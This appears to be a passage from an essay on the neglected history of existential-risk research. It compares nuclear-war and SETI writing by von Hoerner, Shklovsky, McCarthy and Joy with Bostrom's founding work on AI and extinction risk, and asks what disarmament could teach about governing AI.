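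The literary scholar Tyler Austin Harper gave a less flattering history in *The New York Times* in 2024. He argued that there was a similar panic in the 1920s, when Winston Churchill asked in a magazine article whether we would all commit suicide. Harper thinks that such panics often express the anxiety of elites who fear losing their position. His comparison is a useful reminder that fear of extinction is older than the atomic bomb. But Churchill was worried about new explosives of enormous power, and these existed within 21 years, so his fear was well founded even if his reasons for it were selfish.

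In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, both researchers in the field, argued that existential risk research relied too heavily on techno-utopian ideas and technical fixes, and that its policy advice should be more democratic. Their complaint is partly about who takes part in the research. Jehn and colleagues, including Kemp, found that authors in the United States and Britain produce around 60% of the publications, about three-quarters of authors are men, and the ten most prolific authors include no women.

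### What the omissions may have cost

Some omissions mattered little, because later writers worked out the same idea for themselves. Beard and Bronson quote a 2013 estimate that the odds of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 had been 61%, or about 1.4% a year. That is almost exactly the rate in von Hoerner's example from 1972. He had made his number up, so the agreement is a coincidence, but the reasoning is the same.

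The Soviet writer Shklovsky published his 1965 warning in an English-language magazine, and his book with Sagan sold widely in America, so language does not explain why he was neglected. Little of the AI extinction argument was lost with him, because he gave no reason why artificial beings would be dangerous. But the field did lose evidence about its own origins. If fear of intelligent machines came only from transhumanists in California, a sceptic could reasonably treat it as a local enthusiasm that had turned to fear. Shklovsky had the same fear in Moscow a generation earlier, for reasons to do with the life cycle of civilisations. This makes the sociological explanation less convincing, though it does not show that the fear is correct.

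Writing on AI extinction has also left out a practical example of cooperation between rival countries. American and Soviet scientists discussed the end of civilisation together at Byurakan, and later compared climate models, while their governments were aiming missiles at each other. Writers on AI extinction, who come overwhelmingly from wealthy countries, could use that example when they consider how American and Chinese researchers might work together.

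Bostrom included endings other than extinction, which he called "crunches". In 2002 he doubted whether a collapsed civilisation could rise again, since earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal, oil and ores. But he judged a crunch much less likely than a sudden extinction and advised readers not to let it dominate their thinking.

Von Hoerner treated self-destruction and stagnation as a single dilemma. Bostrom's paper connects them less closely. Bostrom lists a repressive world regime as one existential risk. Elsewhere he suggests that a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, may be the only protection against another such risk, the slow evolution of our descendants into something worthless. He adds that a singleton could be democratic and contain great variety, but he does not ask how likely one strong enough to provide that protection would be to stay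 democratic and varied. Von Hoerner had asked that question by the early 1970s, and anyone who now proposes an international body with power to stop AI projects has to answer it.

Thompson and Schneider had lowered the estimates of cooling in a nuclear winter fifteen years before Bostrom wrote that the climatic effects of a large nuclear war "are not well known". His summary was fair, but it left out the early publicity, the corrections and the failed forecast about Kuwait. That history is the field's closest precedent for the problems that people who warn about AI could face.

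They might also have found a useful model for reviewing research in it. Jehn and colleagues recommend that the field produce regular assessments like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up in 1988. The SCOPE study had done something similar for nuclear war a few years earlier.

**The SETI writing of AI pioneers.** McCarthy's essay would have given the field a wide range of possible minds to think about in 1974, including a contented one that stops when its needs are satisfied. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis made the main point more sharply 38 years later. Writers on AI risk have often been told that no serious AI researcher worries about such things. It may have been overlooked for longer that McCarthy and Minsky, who were among the founders of AI research, had both discussed the subject in public by the early 1970s. Neither predicted extinction,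 so quoting them would not have won the argument, but it would have made the worry harder to dismiss.

Bostrom wrote that there was a vast literature on reducing the risk of nuclear war and that he had "nothing to add". He thought a million dollars could transform research on existential risk but would make little difference if spent on world peace. Leaving nuclear war to others was reasonable, but it meant that the field's founding paper contained little about nuclear disarmament, the one case in which governments had agreed to give up large numbers of dangerous devices.

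Joy had made that case central. He wanted researchers to relinquish the most dangerous kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, which the 1972 convention then extended to other countries. He also proposed cutting the world's nuclear weapons to 100, which he believed would end the threat of extinction from them. That number is far below Sagan's threshold, though not low enough to rule out a famine. A weaker version of the idea appeared in 2018, when Joshua Pearce and David Denkenberger calculated that no state needs more than 100 warheads for deterrence. If all nine nuclear states kept that many, the total would be 900, which is within Sagan's range for the threshold.

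Bostrom doubted that bans would work for technologies with large commercial potential, especially if they needed no rare materials or big factories. He preferred "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He thought superintelligence was worth having early because it could help defend against other dangerous technologies. He said it would be dangerous too, but people would have to face that danger at some point anyway.

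Both judgements make more sense for nanotechnology than for AI as it has developed. Someone who expects swarms of lethal replicators has a reason to hurry towards a machine that could stop them, but that reason weakens if the replicators do not come. The most capable AI systems do need scarce specialised chips and enormous data centres, which makes AI more like enriched uranium than Drexler's bacteria, at least while training takes so much computing power. Joy's worry still applies after training, because anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. Disarmament would have been an imperfect guide to controlling AI, but a better one than the field's founders had reason to expect in 2002.
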